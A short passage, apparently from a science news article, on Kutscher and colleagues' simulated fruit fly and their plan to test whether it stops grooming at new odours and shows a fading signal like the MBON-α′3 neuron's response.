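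Kutscher and colleagues expect that richer surroundings might favour different rewards. Their simulated fly can already smell, so they could expose it to new and familiar odours. They could check whether it stops grooming when it smells a new odour, as real flies do, and whether its network contains a signal that fades like the response of MBON-α′3.
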